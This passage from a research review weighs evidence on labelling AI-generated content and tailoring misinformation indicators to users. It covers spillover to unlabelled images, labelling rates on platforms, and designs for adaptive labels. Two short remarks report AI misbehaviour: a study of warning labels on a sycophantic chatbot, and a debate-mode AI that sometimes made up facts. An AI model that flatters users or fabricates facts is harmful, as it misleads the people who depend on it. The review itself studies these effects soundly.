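As with fact-checkers' warnings, the case for tailoring these labels depends on whether their effect changes direction between users. The table shows which characteristics the main studies examined.

| Study | Characteristics examined | Did the effect reverse between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Age, gender and politics, as controls | These controls do not test for a reversal |
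| Wang and colleagues | None among their main tests, which varied the introduction and the article | Does not apply |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Age and digital literacy, among others | Differences were small and inconsistent |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Party, age, education, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI | Possibly by party, but the evidence is weak |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Initial support for the policy | No sign that it changed the effect of disclosing intent |
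| Lin and Zhang | Negative attitude to AI, involvement in the topic | No clear reversal |

The possible reversal by party appears in the detailed results of Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper. Compared with no label, the AI label made messages 4.7 points more persuasive among Republicans and 1.2 points less persuasive among Democrats. Neither change was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 5.9-point gap between the two estimates has a margin of error of about 5.2 points, so it would be barely significant if it were the only comparison. But the researchers examined five characteristics, and only about 320 participants were Republicans, divided among three versions of the label. A new experiment should test the difference before a platform acts on it.

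Among the older half of participants, messages with an AI label were 3.1 points less persuasive than the same messages with a human-expert label, and this difference remained significant after the correction. However, a platform would usually be choosing between an AI label and no label, and in that comparison the difference for older participants was only 1.4 points and not significant.

Attitude to AI is the most obvious trait to test, and Lin and Zhang found that it influenced how much their label changed credibility. The table shows the change for people with average attitudes and for people whose attitudes were one standard deviation more or less negative.

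| Attitude to AI | False food posts | True food posts | True disease posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less negative | +1.42 | −0.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Average | +1.05 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| More negative | +0.69 | −0.44 | −0.22 |

People who disliked AI more believed labelled falsehoods about food less, but they also lost more confidence in labelled truths. Their attitude to AI made no significant difference for false posts about disease. Involvement, meaning how relevant and important people found the topic, had no consistent effect.

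The label reduced discernment about food in all three groups, so it would make sense to replace it for everyone rather than vary it by group. If the trend for false food posts continued in a straight line, the label would start to help only at a score of about 4.5 out of 5 for negative attitudes toward AI, nearly three standard deviations above average. Few participants could have scored that high. Participants also answered the attitude questions after reading the posts, so the labels may have influenced their answers.

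Other research also suggests that attitude to AI affects how strongly people react. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. Trust still fell among people with favourable views of AI, but by less, while age, gender and similar characteristics mattered little. This supports measuring attitude to AI instead of demographics if a platform tailors its labels.

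A reversal is more likely on matters of taste. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read a very short story with an AI label, a human label or no author. On average, the labels had no reliable effect on enjoyment or willingness to recommend the story. But the more favourably people viewed AI, the more they recommended the story when it had an AI label, a pattern that did not appear with the human label. If the average effect is close to zero and the effect rises with attitude, the AI label probably makes enthusiasts more willing to recommend the story and critics less willing. A platform has no obvious reason to correct for this, since neither group is mistaken about a fact.

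## Whether AI labels change sharing and trust in unlabelled content

An AI label that slightly lowers belief in a post does more good if it also reduces sharing, and less if it makes unlabelled content look more convincing. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly with questionnaires but in a few cases with records of what people did.

### What people say they would like and share

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI labels that differed in tone, icon and colour, position and amount of detail. Each of the 911 participants judged eight images, four real and four made or altered by AI, displayed in frames that resembled social media posts. Participants saw either one label design on all eight images or no labels.

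All ten label designs made people more likely to think that AI was involved. A plain "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture had the largest effect, raising this belief by 0.45 standard deviations. People put the most trust in a longer description modelled on Content Credentials, which scored 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for the least trusted label.

The labels had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the posts. But these ratings had little room to fall. Even without labels, the average willingness to like a post was only about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group was also small, with 648 ratings from about 81 people, which leaves a margin of error of at least 0.08 points either way for likes. Half the labels were wrong because they also appeared on the real images, so the results mix reactions to accurate and inaccurate labels.

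An earlier experiment in China did find a small, unwelcome effect on sharing intention. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, had 800 people read four texts about health and food, two accurate and two false. Half saw a label on every text saying that AI had generated it. The table gives participants' average willingness to share the texts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

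| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate texts | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| False texts | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Difference | 1.34 | 1.05 |

The label had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing intention, but it significantly narrowed the gap between accurate and false texts, by about a fifth. Lin and Zhang found a much stronger effect of this kind on credibility.

In Li and Yang's study, the label made people less willing to share the accurate texts, but it was probably wrong on those texts, which were real news items and advertisements. ChatGPT had written the false ones. Li and Yang also recruited the whole labelled group before the unlabelled one. Comparing accurate with false texts would cancel out a difference in the groups' general willingness to share, but not a difference in their judgement.

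A label's wording seems to matter more for sharing than for belief. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises research in which labels that only stated an AI origin had little effect on engagement intentions, while labels that warned of harm did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. A platform worried mainly about the spread of false posts could therefore start by changing the wording for all users.

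### Likes and views on real platforms

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made AI disclosure mandatory. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the data covered about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes.

This is consistent with the null result from Gamage and colleagues. A 7% fall in people's willingness to like a post, measured from the bottom of the scale, would lower the average in that experiment by only about 0.05 points, which is within the margin of error. Questionnaires of that size can rule out a large effect on engagement, but they can easily miss a smaller one that would matter to people who earn a living from their posts.

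A before-and-after comparison can mislead because creators may have changed what they posted and TikTok may have changed what it recommended. Carney and colleagues also ran randomized experiments, which rule out those explanations, and disclosure reduced engagement there too. Copenhagen Business School describes similar research by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer. People engaged less with identical content when it had an "AI-generated" label, and the drop was significantly smaller when the label described it as AI-enhanced.

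Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, made a more careful comparison on another large video platform. They compared the change in categories with a lot of AI content with the change in categories with little, so that anything affecting the whole platform would cancel out. Plays and likes of AI videos fell after the disclosure policy began, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones.

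Li and colleagues suggest that open disclosure eases viewers' distrust. But creators who disclose may be more professional, or a platform may be more likely to notice and label videos that are already popular. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

The direction of the effect may depend on the kind of content. The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes research in which disclosure on short videos raised engagement, perhaps because viewers were curious, but lowered the videos' perceived quality. A randomised trial on a live platform would give a better answer, and *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* sets out one on a major knowledge-sharing site. The trial has five groups, uses tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative", and counts actual clicks and likes.

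Likes are also a poor measure of the most important outcome, whether false posts spread less. A viewer may refuse to like an AI-made video because it took no effort, but still forward it to a friend. Most AI-made posts aren't false, so a 7% loss of likes falls mostly on honest creators and gives them a reason to leave the label off.

### Pictures without a label

People who see AI labels on some pictures may assume that the unlabelled ones are genuine. This is called the implied authenticity effect, a form of spillover named after the implied truth effect of fact-checkers' warnings.

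Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some AI images affects belief in unlabelled ones, using 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed authentic news photographs, and six showed images made or altered with AI that had circulated on social media. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For every post, participants rated whether the pictured event had really taken place.

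The table shows how the labels changed these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pictures | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −9.1 |
| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −9.3 |
| All pictures without a label | +1.9 |
| Authentic photographs without a label | +2.4 |
| AI images without a label | +1.1 (not significant) |

The spillover was about a fifth as large as the direct effect. For the implied truth effect, the ratio is about a third.

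It was reasonable for participants to believe unlabelled pictures more. Three of the twelve posts were labelled, and six of the other nine were authentic, so a missing label raised the chance that a picture was authentic from 50% to 67%. Someone who knew how the experiment worked should have raised their estimate by 17 points, but participants raised theirs by about two.

The spillover is harmful only where it increases belief in unlabelled AI images. The authentic photographs showed real events, so believing them more was an improvement. The estimates suggest that belief in the authentic photographs rose more, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

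Pawelczyk and colleagues found no reliable difference in either the direct effect or the spillover by users' age, education, politics, internet skills or the other characteristics they tested. This gives no support to tailoring labels to users, but the sample was young and skilled with the internet, only 27 participants were on the political right, and the study did not measure general trust or scepticism.

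A larger project found the same spillover. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some AI images had labels, people judged the unlabelled content more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

### How much a platform has to label

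The ratio of one to five makes it possible to estimate when labelling does more harm than good. Suppose a platform labels a share *p* of its AI images. Each labelled image loses 9.2 points of perceived authenticity, the average for the two labels, and each unlabelled one gains 1.9. The average change over all AI images is then

−9.2*p* + 1.9(1 − *p*)

The net effect of labels on average belief in AI images is zero when *p* is about 17%. Below that, people would on average believe AI images more than they would without labels. If the spillover is a fraction *r* of the direct effect, the two effects cancel when *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*).

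Real platforms are mostly above this level, but not by a wide margin. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Experts examined a sample of posts on sensitive subjects and identified the deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. The platforms had labelled only 33% of these. When the researchers uploaded AI-made content that still contained standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled 61% of it.

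Labelling rates were lower in other tests. Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that in a 2026 test by the same publication, the rate was roughly 50% on YouTube and 14% on Instagram.

The next table applies the formula to some of these rates. The middle column uses the spillover for all unlabelled images, and the last column uses the smaller, less certain figure for AI images alone.

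| Share of AI images with a label | Average change if spillover is 1.9 | Average change if spillover is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram, Indicator's test) | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 33% (deepfakes in the audit) | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| 61% (test uploads in the audit) | −4.9 | −5.2 |
| 100% | −9.2 | −9.2 |

A platform that labels a third of its AI images gets about a fifth to a quarter of the benefit of labelling them all. Most of the shortfall comes from the unlabelled images, where labelling has no direct effect. With the larger figure, spillover accounts for only 1.3 of the 7.4 points lost.

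These estimates assume that spillover stays the same at every rate of labelling, but the experiment tested only one rate, 50%. A missing label ought to be more persuasive on a platform that labels nearly everything. Suppose half of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, which is plausible for some users. Tubefilter (2026) cites a finding by the company Kapwing that low-effort AI videos made up more than half of the posts recommended to new TikTok accounts. If the platform labels 14% of the AI pictures, 46% of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real. If it labels 90%, only 9% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made. Readers would then have good reason to trust unlabelled pictures, and would be more likely to believe the few fakes that the platform missed.

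The formula also counts every image equally, though one popular unlabelled fake could outweigh many harmless labelled pictures. The deepfakes in the audit had a median of 160,000 views, and people who set out to deceive are the least likely to disclose their use of AI.

### Genuine photographs and false claims

In the German experiment, every authentic photograph illustrated a real event. Spillover is more dangerous when a genuine photograph accompanies a lie, such as an old flood picture attached to an invented report of a new flood. That post would not get an AI label even if the platform's detection worked perfectly.

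*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports a survey in which 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 claims, half of them true, each with a picture. Half of the pictures were AI-made, split equally between true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels with errors. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

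| Post | Belief in the claim with labels | Better or worse judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Lower | Better |
| True claim, AI picture | Lower | Worse |
| False claim, human-made picture | Higher | Worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | No detectable change | Neither |

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures, as intended, but only slightly. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. Across all posts, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just significant. The labels made people doubt posts with AI pictures and accept some false posts without AI pictures. People's threshold for believing a claim did not change, so the labels did not make them more sceptical in general.

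One possible explanation is that people expected the platform to label all false content. Another is that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a photograph taken out of context. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in their study of headlines, so the effect may depend on pictures.

The labels influenced people who doubted them. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said afterwards that they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% thought that some human-made pictures had been labelled by mistake, though the questions may have suggested these ideas to them. In the group that saw labels with errors, a third of the AI pictures had no label and a third of the human-made ones were falsely labelled, but participants still used the labels to decide which claims to believe. Even so, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

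A warning label or a note about the date of the old flood photograph would address the mistake, and it would be equally accurate for every reader. A tailored label would not help, because the platform has no AI label to adapt.

### Reminders of AI and trust in genuine news

The opposite danger is that people might stop believing genuine news as well if they are constantly reminded that AI can fake anything. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong reminder on 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some participants watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, to produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine and AI tools had produced the other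 four.

The video about fake news raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16%, so a reader who would otherwise call half of the items fake would call about 54% of them fake. The increase did not differ detectably between genuine and false items, and readers did not get better at telling them apart, so the video made them more sceptical in general.

The evidence for the increase is fairly weak, though. The analysis that found it treated each person's eight answers as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a threshold for each participant instead, the groups did not differ significantly. They also found no evidence that the video had a different effect on people who already knew about generative AI.

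A label on a single post is a much milder reminder than a video about deception, and the label that Wang and colleagues tested did not significantly raise concern about misinformation. Frequent labels might have a larger effect over months, but single-session experiments cannot detect that.

Even when a reminder lowers trust, people may not read less news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short quiz. Half tried to identify the AI-generated pictures in three pairs and averaged only 28% correct. The rest named the countries where similar pictures had been taken and averaged 88%.

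The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news outlet and social network the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. But the newspaper's records for about 6,000 participants showed that those who had taken the AI quiz visited its pages 2.5% more than the comparison group over the next three days. After five months, they were about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, which amounted to a third fewer cancellations.

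Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage by checking its pictures, readers' trust in the newspaper will fall a little and their trust in the alternatives will fall more, so the newspaper's advantage will grow.

However, the participants were mostly loyal customers. About 94% were subscribers, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at about 2.9 out of 3. People who distrust all newspapers might react to the same quiz by giving up on news. The experiment found no increase in visits among light readers, but they visited so rarely that it could not have detected a 2.5% rise.

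When the researchers surveyed a different group of 1,683 people in February 2026, the quiz no longer raised concern about misinformation, possibly because readers by then knew how convincing AI pictures could be.

Surveys alone could mislead a platform that wants to adapt labels to trust. A survey taken just after the quiz would have classed some readers as slightly more distrustful of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* when, according to the newspaper's records, they were starting to read it more.

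## Ways to build an indicator that adapts to the user

An adaptive indicator repeats four steps. The system estimates the user's disposition, chooses a form of the indicator to suit it, shows that form, and revises the estimate based on the user's response. Few researchers have built a system that does all four. Most published designs cover one or two steps, and several show every user the same display, which they can expand for as much detail as they want.

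### Two users in the loop

Suppose the social network from the flood example sometimes asks readers whether they believe a story with an AI-made picture. Fact-checkers have already checked these stories, so the network can mark each answer right or wrong. It keeps a score for each user, which is positive if the user's mistakes are mostly believing false stories and negative if they are mostly rejecting true ones.

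The label always shows that AI made the picture and whether other newspapers confirm the story. The score determines only which of these two facts appears in large type.

```
score = 0
for each checked post:
    if score > 0.25:     form = "picture in large type"
    elif score < -0.25:  form = "other reports in large type"
    else:                form = "standard"
    show the label in this form
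    ask the user whether the story is true
    error = +1 if she believed a false story
            -1 if she rejected a true story
             0 if she was right
    score = 0.8 * score + 0.2 * error
```

The table follows a trusting user and a sceptic through five posts.

| Post | Trusting user | Her new score | Sceptic | His new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes a false story | +0.20 | Rejects a true story | −0.20 |
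| 2 | Believes a false story | +0.36 | Rejects a true story | −0.36 |
| 3 | Correct | +0.29 | Rejects a true story | −0.49 |
| 4 | Correct | +0.23 | Correct | −0.39 |
| 5 | Believes a false story | +0.38 | Correct | −0.31 |

From the third post on, the sceptic sees, in large type, "Two other newspapers confirm the flood" if the story is true or "No other newspaper reports this flood" if it is false. The trusting user sees "AI made this picture" in large type on posts 3 and 4. She judges both correctly, so her score drops below 0.25 and the network shows her the standard label again on post 5, where she repeats her earlier mistake.

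The tailored label may have been helping her. The network can't determine whether it was, because it estimates her disposition from answers that the label influenced. It could show the standard label on a random share of posts and update the score only from those, but it would then learn more slowly, and users would sometimes see a label that suits them less.

The loop can also react to chance. A user with no leaning either way who is wrong about 30% of posts, equally often in each direction, has a 4.5% chance of making the same kind of mistake on any two consecutive posts. Two such mistakes are enough to change her label if her score was near 0. Giving each answer less weight would prevent most of these switches, but the network would take longer to identify users who do lean one way.

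### What can vary

The type size in this example is one of several things a system could adapt.

| What varies | Two possible versions for the flood post |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "This story is true" or "This story is false" |
| Wording | "AI made this picture" or "This is not a photograph" |
| Named source | "The newspaper says AI made this picture" or "The file's record shows that AI made this picture" |
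| Level of detail | An icon or the full provenance record |
| Prominence | A line below the post or a panel over the picture |
| Timing | When the post appears or when the user presses "Share" |

If an indicator shows two users opposite verdicts on the same story, at least one verdict is wrong. The elements in the other rows can vary without this problem, because both versions can be accurate and anyone can check them against the same facts.

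A system that fits the verdict to the user is designed to match her opinion. If she believes nine out of ten false stories, a perfect system would mark those stories as accurate. It could save her time or remind her of what she would think on reflection, but it would have no independent information to correct her with.

Changing how a label is presented can amount to changing its verdict. If a platform made a "False" label so faint that people who dislike fact-checkers never noticed it, those users would in effect get no verdict.

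An adaptive indicator also needs versions that differ in their effects, and stronger wording doesn't always make a difference. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a label that disclosed the chatbot's sycophancy lowered people's moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. A stronger label that also described the impact of sycophancy lowered it by 0.16. A system that moved users from the first label to the second would not reduce their moral trust any further.

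Varying the source named in the warning looks a little more promising because, in Horne's study, people with little trust in news organisations responded best to the AI tool's warnings. However, the possible gain was small.

### An AI that learns one user's judgments

Of these designs, the one with the most complete feedback loop varies the verdict itself from user to user. In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) built an AI that trains on one person's judgments of tweets and predicts how that person would judge other tweets. They wanted an alternative to platforms deciding what is true for everyone. The AI could, for example, step in when a user was about to share a post that she would probably call inaccurate if she thought about it.

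The researchers also tested whether seeing the predictions changed people's judgments. Each participant rated 78 tweets about COVID-19 as accurate or inaccurate, in three sets of 26. The first set trained two identical copies of the AI. During the second, one copy made predictions that the participant couldn't see. During the third, the other copy's prediction appeared beside each tweet. Both copies kept retraining after about every four judgments. With a single copy, the AI would have had more training by the third set, and participants might have agreed with it more for that reason alone.

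The 50 participants in this analysis agreed with the AI's predictions 65.6% of the time when they couldn't see them and 74.7% of the time when they could. Assuming that nobody changed their mind away from the AI, seeing its predictions removed about a quarter of the disagreements. This happened even though participants knew that the AI was only guessing their opinions and that their job was to correct it. The gap widened as they judged more tweets. Their confidence in their answers didn't change significantly.

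Every participant judged first with the predictions hidden and then with them visible, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the difference. Still, the result points to a serious problem for any adaptive indicator, because once a user starts to follow the predictions, the AI trains on answers it helped to produce. A platform that measured success by agreement would report 74.7%, although the AI could predict only 65.6% of the judgments people made without its help. The platform could measure the AI's accuracy on unaided judgments by hiding some predictions, as the experiment did.

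Asking users to explain their judgments may reduce the AI's influence on them. Participants had to explain at least three judgments in each set. On the tweets they explained, they agreed with the visible predictions about as often as with the hidden ones. But they chose which tweets to explain, and tended to choose those they were confident about, where the AI would have had less influence anyway. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Settling the question would require asking participants to explain their judgments on randomly chosen tweets.

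Of the 54 people whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 36 rated the predictions "somewhat good" or better. Twenty-five liked the idea of using the AI as a first filter for blatantly false content. Six objected that there is one objective truth or that experts should do the judging. One of them wrote that an AI based on personal feelings "will cater to that, and I don't necessarily want that".

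### Share buttons for active and passive users

A system can also keep the verdict the same for everyone and adapt what users can do with it. *Personalized Interaction-Focused Interventions for Mitigating Misinformation* (Siddiqui, 2022) proposes designs for active users, who post and share a lot, and passive users, who mostly read. The aim is to make "the truth louder" by getting people to share more verified posts and fewer unverified ones.

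The proposal builds on the Fogg Behavior Model, in which people act when they have enough motivation and ability and something prompts them. A motivated active user who sees a true post needs only to know that it is true. A motivated passive user finds sharing harder and might use a simpler or more private way to do it. When a post is false, the passive user needs only to know that it is false, because not sharing is easy for them, while the active user finds it hard not to share. People with little motivation need an incentive.

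Siddiqui tested parts of this in 2021 with 1,006 American crowdworkers. Each saw four true and four false headlines, all labelled with a verdict from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and chose what they would do with each one. Half had the usual like, comment and share buttons. The other half also had buttons to share the related fact-check publicly or privately, and could choose whether to share true posts publicly or privately.

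Everyone in a condition saw the same design, so this system was not adaptive. Siddiqui later sorted participants into three groups by applying k-means to their answers about social media use. The table shows how often they chose to share.

| | Active | Moderately active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts, usual buttons | 49% | 28% | 6% |
| True posts or their fact-checks, extra buttons | 74% | 48% | 19% |
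| True posts themselves, extra buttons | 63% | 35% | 11% |
| False posts, usual buttons | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| False posts themselves, extra buttons | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| Fact-checks of false posts, extra buttons | 43% | 27% | 15% |

Sharing of true information rose by 25, 20 and 13 percentage points. Some of that increase probably came from offering people four kinds of sharing instead of one, which gave them more chances to tick something. These figures also measure intentions to share, not observed shares.

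The results give little support to matching the buttons to the user. Passive users tripled their sharing of true posts, but active users gained more in percentage points, even though the extra buttons should have helped passive users most. Active users shared false posts almost as often as before, although the design should have helped them hold back. The extra buttons increased the sharing of true information in all three groups, so a platform that wanted this effect could give them to everyone.

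Incentives are a better candidate for tailoring. Among active users, 57% said badges would encourage them to combat misinformation, and 33% chose information about how their participation helped friends and community. Among passive users, 22% chose badges and 47% chose information about their impact. Tailoring needs this kind of reversal between groups, but these are stated preferences, and Siddiqui did not test the effect of giving people badges.

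### Percentages and gauges for everyone

Other designs give everyone the same indicator but put more information into it. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) compared a coarse indicator with a fine-grained one. Each of the 537 participants rated one health post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw a simulated AI assistant's verdict, and rated the post again. The coarse version labelled the claim true or false. The fine-grained version gave a probability, such as 80% true and 20% false, with a pie chart.

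Participants found the percentages more informative and were more inclined to use a system that offered them, although neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five ratings. Opinions about the post changed by similar amounts with both versions. The experiment couldn't rule out a modest difference in persuasion, but it gives platforms no reason to expect percentages to be more persuasive.

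People also ignored much of the added precision. A higher percentage moved opinions further when the assistant leaned towards "true", but the figure made no detectable difference when the assistant leaned towards "false". A post rated 40% likely to be true fared about as badly as one rated 5%. Participants seem to have read any figure below half as "false".

Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues (2022), in *Templates and Trust-o-meters*, saw a similar drop with a gauge for Wikipedia articles. The gauge has five coloured segments, and readers who hover over it see the factors behind the score, each with a short explanation. In an experiment with 383 people, the two highest readings raised trust in the article by about one point on a seven-point scale. Trust fell only a little between dark green and light green but sharply at yellow, so a middling score worked much like a warning.

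Because the researchers assigned the readings at random, the experiment shows that people follow the gauge but does not show that it helps them recognise good articles. Moving the gauge from its lowest to its highest reading changed trust in Wikipedia as a whole by about 2.0 points among readers who had never seen one of its discussion pages, where editors argue over articles. Among readers who had seen one, trust moved in the same direction by about 0.9 points. A site might want to explain to newcomers that disputes are a normal part of writing an encyclopedia, but it could show that explanation to everyone in the hover panel.

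In *Context, Credibility, and Control*, Sangwan and Mäkitalo (2025) aimed for a system that accounts for users' biases. The version they tested showed all 14 participants the same panel of sources, sorted by political leaning. It also had a debate mode, in which users argued for or against a claim and an AI responded to what they wrote. This mode adapted its replies to each user's arguments, but it didn't estimate the user's disposition or change the display to suit it. About 79% of participants preferred the debate to an ordinary chatbot. Some of them noticed that the AI occasionally made up facts.

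A fixed design can still suit a particular group. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, wrote cues in plain Chinese for people aged 60 and over. The cues, shown below a chatbot's answer, were source labels and a reminder to check with authorities or professionals. Among 200 participants, the intention to verify the answer rose from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not compare these cues with ones written for the general public or show them to younger people, so the benefit may have nothing to do with age.

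### Credits for AI use

An experimental social media feed applies the layered approach to pictures. In *Unspectacular Feed*, creators list the AI techniques they used, explain why they used them, attach the original image and mark the altered regions. An automatic detector checks for undisclosed AI use. Viewers see a short label and can click it for the full record, which is the same for everyone, however trusting or sceptical.

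Fifteen viewers rated posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, some with real pictures and some with pictures made or edited with AI. In 26 of the 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture. That response is sensible when an accurate label marks an artificial image. An adaptive system would draw the wrong conclusion from it if the system treated satisfaction with a label as a sign of trust in the post, or low trust in the post as a sign that the label had failed.

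More detail also gives creators more chances to make mistakes. Of another 15 people who acted as creators, one described the editing of three still images as audio cleanup. Given a fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike, six marked nearly all of it as artificial, three marked only part of it and six marked nothing. The detector could catch only some of these omissions. In the researchers' own test, it flagged 73 of 100 fully generated images but only 35 of 100 edited ones. Adapting the record to each viewer would not correct these errors.

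### Letting users choose

The same feed has a switch that blurs the AI-made regions of a picture and puts the creator's explanation on top. Viewers can read the explanation before deciding whether to reveal the blurred regions. The system adapts to viewers without needing an estimate of their disposition, but it depends on creators to mark the right regions.

In TikTok's test, a user control over the amount of AI content affects which posts appear in the feed, while the blur changes how a post looks. Tang and colleagues suggest a third kind of control, which would let users switch between the types of evidence an indicator summarises, such as a post's writing style or its source's record.

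Selectable labelling services let users decide who does the labelling. In 2024, the social network Bluesky began letting users subscribe to labelling services run by outside groups and choose whether each label would hide a post, add a warning or have no effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a similar option for their AI, which could train on the judgments of people or organisations the user trusts instead of the user's own.

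Two users of such services may again see different verdicts on the same post, but each verdict comes from a named service that has its own reasons and can disagree with the subscriber. An AI trained only on her past opinions has no independent basis for its verdicts. A user could still subscribe only to services that agree with her, or switch off warnings that would have helped her.

People want different amounts of help. In a survey of 32 people by Sangwan and Mäkitalo, 47% preferred a direct true-or-false label and 41% preferred AI-assisted reasoning with context and other points of view. The sample is small, so the near-even split is only a rough guide, but it suggests that any single default would disappoint many users. A setting that lets users choose between the two could serve both groups without a personality test.

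### Labels that people stop noticing

An indicator only helps users who notice it. In the first experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, 48.5% of readers missed the notices at the top of a Wikipedia article, although the task was designed to draw attention to them. A second experiment varied a notice's position, size and movement. Doubling its height made no difference. In the top right corner, ten of 18 people noticed a version that blinked slowly and six of 18 noticed one that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

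Repetition makes the problem worse through habituation, a "decreased response to repeated stimulation" in a definition that Tang and colleagues quote from earlier research. This is a well-known problem with security warnings, which people learn to dismiss without reading. There is also a related false alarm effect, in which people who have seen inaccurate warnings start to doubt accurate ones. Tang and colleagues think percentages might reduce both effects, but their experiment could not test this because each participant saw only one post.

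Security research also distinguishes warnings by how much they interrupt. A contextual warning sits beside the content, while an interstitial one covers it until the user responds. Interstitial warnings are harder to miss but slow the user down on every post. An adaptive system could reserve them for posts that a particular user is likely to misjudge and put a small label beside the rest. Each user would then see fewer interruptions, which would be a reason to tailor prominence even if everyone responded best to the same wording.

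The indicator could go wrong if the system misidentified habituation. A user who stops opening the explanations behind labels may have stopped noticing the labels, or she may have learned what they say. A system designed only for the first case would make the labels larger, and would enlarge them again if she got used to the new size. A better response would be to change the look of a few labels while keeping their content the same. If she then started opening the explanations again, she had probably stopped noticing the old labels.

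An indicator could also adapt to how a user makes decisions. Psychologists distinguish heuristic processing, in which people rely on quick cues, from systematic processing, in which they weigh the evidence. A security warning for someone who decides quickly might state the danger and the safe choice in one line, while a more deliberate person might want to know what the software detected. A trust indicator could similarly show a plain verdict to the first reader and the supporting evidence to the second.

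But people weigh evidence only when they have the time and motivation, so one person may use both styles in a single evening. She might scroll past the flood story on a bus, then study it an hour later after learning that the flood hit her sister's town. A system that had classified her as a quick decider would give her one line when she wanted the full record. A label with a clear verdict on top and the evidence one click below would work for her both times.

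## Tests of tailored warnings against uniform ones

A tailored warning can work better than no warning and still be no better than a uniform one. To find out whether tailoring is worth the effort, a platform has to compare it with the best single label it could show everyone. Few experiments do this, and several that seem to support tailoring instead compare it with no warning or with a deliberately mismatched one.

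### The gain from tailoring

An assignment policy is a rule that decides which user gets which label or message. The most that such a policy can add to the best uniform label is

gain = E[max over *a* of τ(*a*, *X*)] − max over *a* of E[τ(*a*, *X*)]

Here *a* is one of the available labels, and *X* is what the platform knows about a user, such as age or trust in news. The symbol τ(*a*, *X*) is the average effect of label *a* on users with characteristics *X*, compared with no label and measured so that higher is better. E is the average over all users. The term before the minus sign is the average effect when the platform gives each kind of user the label that works best for them. The term after it is the average effect when the platform gives everyone the one label that works best on average.

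In the earlier example with Skeptics and Believers, giving each group its best label raised discernment by 10 points on average. The best single label raised it by 7, so tailoring added 3 points.

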